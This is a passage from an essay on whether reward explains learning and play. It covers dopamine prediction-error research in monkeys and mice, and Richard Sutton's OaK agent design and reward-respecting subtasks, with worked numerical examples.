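Researchers would not have to infer the reward signal from behaviour if they could find it in the brain. The best candidate is dopamine, a chemical messenger that some neurons release. Wolfram Schultz and others recorded these neurons in monkeys and found that they fired in a burst when the animal got juice it didn't expect. After a light had preceded the juice many times, the neurons fired at the light instead, and if the juice then failed to arrive, they briefly stopped firing. In 1997 Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that this pattern closely matches the prediction error in reinforcement learning, the difference between what the agent gets and what it expected.

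The mouse with the blue door shows the match. The first time it eats the sugar, it expects no reward and gets 1, so the error is +1. Once it expects 1, the error when it eats the sugar is 0. If someone then removes the sugar, the error is −1. The signal therefore tracks the difference between actual and expected reward, rather than the reward itself, and the brain can use it to update its estimates.

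Researchers can also switch on the dopamine signal directly. In 2011 Ilana Witten and colleagues engineered rats so that light would activate their dopamine neurons, and the rats learned to poke their noses into a hole just to get the light. Dopamine offers a way to avoid the circular reasoning of calling something rewarding because the animal repeats the action that produced it. A theorist who thinks control is rewarding can predict that gaining it unexpectedly will cause a burst of dopamine, and then measure whether it does.

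It isn't certain that the burst of dopamine activity after a surprising event is about reward. Peter Redgrave and Kevin Gurney argued in 2006 that it often comes too early for that. It typically starts within about a tenth of a second of a sudden event, usually before the animal has moved its eyes to see what the event was. Dopamine neurons also respond to unexpected flashes and sounds that have never led to anything good. Redgrave and Gurney proposed that the burst helps an animal discover which events it causes. After a surprising event, the burst marks what the animal was just doing, so the animal tends to do it again. If the event follows again, the animal can gradually narrow down which part of its behaviour produced it.

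Their proposal would fit the babies with mobiles, and it makes discovering one's influence central to learning. But it doesn't describe a drive for empowerment, because the burst responds to surprise and fades once the animal can predict the event, whereas empowerment over a light switch lasts as long as the switch works. An animal that learned this way would find out what it can do, but might not value being able to do it. The timing argument is also weaker than it first appeared, because Schultz later described the response as having an early part that occurs with almost any striking event and a slightly later part that reflects the event's value.

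Francesca Greenstreet and colleagues (2025) found a dopamine signal that doesn't depend on value. They trained mice to go left or right according to the pitch of a sound. Dopamine in the tail of the striatum, a region that helps to select actions, reflected how unexpected the mouse's movement was, given the sound. Suppose this part of the brain predicts with a probability of 0.5 that the mouse will go left after a high tone. If the mouse goes left, the error is 0.5. If the prediction then moves halfway towards what happened, it rises to 0.75, and the next time the mouse goes left after that tone, the error is only 0.25. The calculation doesn't include whether the mouse got water as a reward.

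The researchers changed this signal and showed that it strengthens the link between a sound and whatever the mouse usually does when it hears that sound. The mice couldn't learn from this signal which choice was rewarded. They needed the ordinary reward signal for that, and the other signal then helped turn the successful choice into a stable habit.

The signal in the tail of the striatum is a problem for anyone who defines reward as whatever strengthens behaviour. It strengthens behaviour, but the mouse isn't trying to get more of it. If the mouse were, it would keep doing unusual things, but the signal makes its behaviour more predictable. So some behaviour persists for a reason that is neither reward nor influence. That supports the suggestion that babies who kept turning their heads for lights they barely looked at were partly acting from habit, although Greenstreet and colleagues studied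 adult mice, not infants.

### Sutton's account of play

Sutton has given a reward-first explanation of play. In a lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he showed a video of a baby moving from one toy to the next and put her behaviour into words: "Can I get that toy's sound to occur again?" According to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026), he argued that the baby is setting herself problems rather than playing at random, and that nobody could have built all of those problems in beforehand.

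The lecture was about OaK, his design for an agent that learns throughout its life. The abstract from MIT CSAIL, the laboratory that hosted it, lists five steps. The agent creates a new feature, such as "the toy is making its sound". It sets itself the problem of bringing that feature about, learns a way to do so, learns what else happens when it does, and uses this knowledge to plan. The agent's overall aim is still reward, and the problems it sets itself serve that aim.

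Sutton, Machado and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, had worked out how an agent might choose such problems. Their agent keeps receiving its ordinary rewards while it works on a problem, and gets a bonus if it stops when the chosen feature is present:

bonus = (highest weight − present weight) × strength of the feature

A feature's weight is how much it currently adds to the agent's estimate of future reward. The agent learns to produce a feature in advance because it may matter more later. Suppose the sound of a rattle adds 0.1 now but has sometimes added 0.6. The bonus for ending with the sound on is then 0.5. A baby who would lose 1 point of reward by crawling over sharp bricks to reach the rattle should go round them. If the sound had always added 0.1, the bonus would be 0, and the baby would have no reason to set itself the problem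 of producing the sound.

Sutton and colleagues illustrate this with two rooms joined by a doorway. The agent starts in one room and earns 1 point for reaching a goal in the other, but loses a point for each step through a patch of floor between the start and the doorway. The best route takes longer because it avoids the patch, and it is worth about 0.84 with a discount factor of 0.99. An agent that had learned to reach the doorway while taking its rewards into account found the best plan much faster than one that could plan only with single steps. Learning the shortest path to the doorway made planning slower than using single steps alone. They suggest this may be because that path crosses the patch, so it was rarely part of a good route, or because the extra option gave the agent more to calculate at each step.

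This account makes different predictions from one based on empowerment alone. A test could use two toys that are equally easy to control. One toy's sound brings a snack only on some days, and a coloured light shows which days those are. The other toy's sound never brings a snack. On a day without snacks, an agent that wants only empowerment should have no preference between the toys, and an agent that wants only snacks should ignore both. If play is practice for times when a feature becomes valuable, a child should play more with the first toy. Without the light, the child might prefer that toy only because its sound had become a secondary reward. The child should also avoid any painful route to the toy, whereas an agent that wants only empowerment would avoid it only if the pain reduced what the agent could do.

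The prediction about toys assumes that babies visibly work on their problems, a claim made only in the lecture. Under the 2022 method, an agent can learn to solve one problem while it is busy with something else, so its behaviour need not show which problems it is learning to solve. Sutton also admitted in the lecture that he can't yet show large-scale examples of OaK, mainly because networks that keep learning tend to forget what they knew or lose the ability to learn more.

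The babies with mobiles are harder for Sutton to explain. The movement of a mobile had presumably never brought them food or relief from pain, so its weight should have stayed near 0, and they should not have learned how to produce it. But Sutton doesn't limit reward to bodily pleasures. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview published by Patel, he said that an animal's reward is to gain pleasure and avoid pain, and that reward should also include a part for understanding the environment better. A new mobile would then be valuable while there was something to learn from it.

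With that addition, Sutton's account is close to White's. It predicts that babies will lose interest in a mobile once they fully understand it, unless its movement has begun to lead to something else they want, whereas babies who value control for its own sake should keep kicking.
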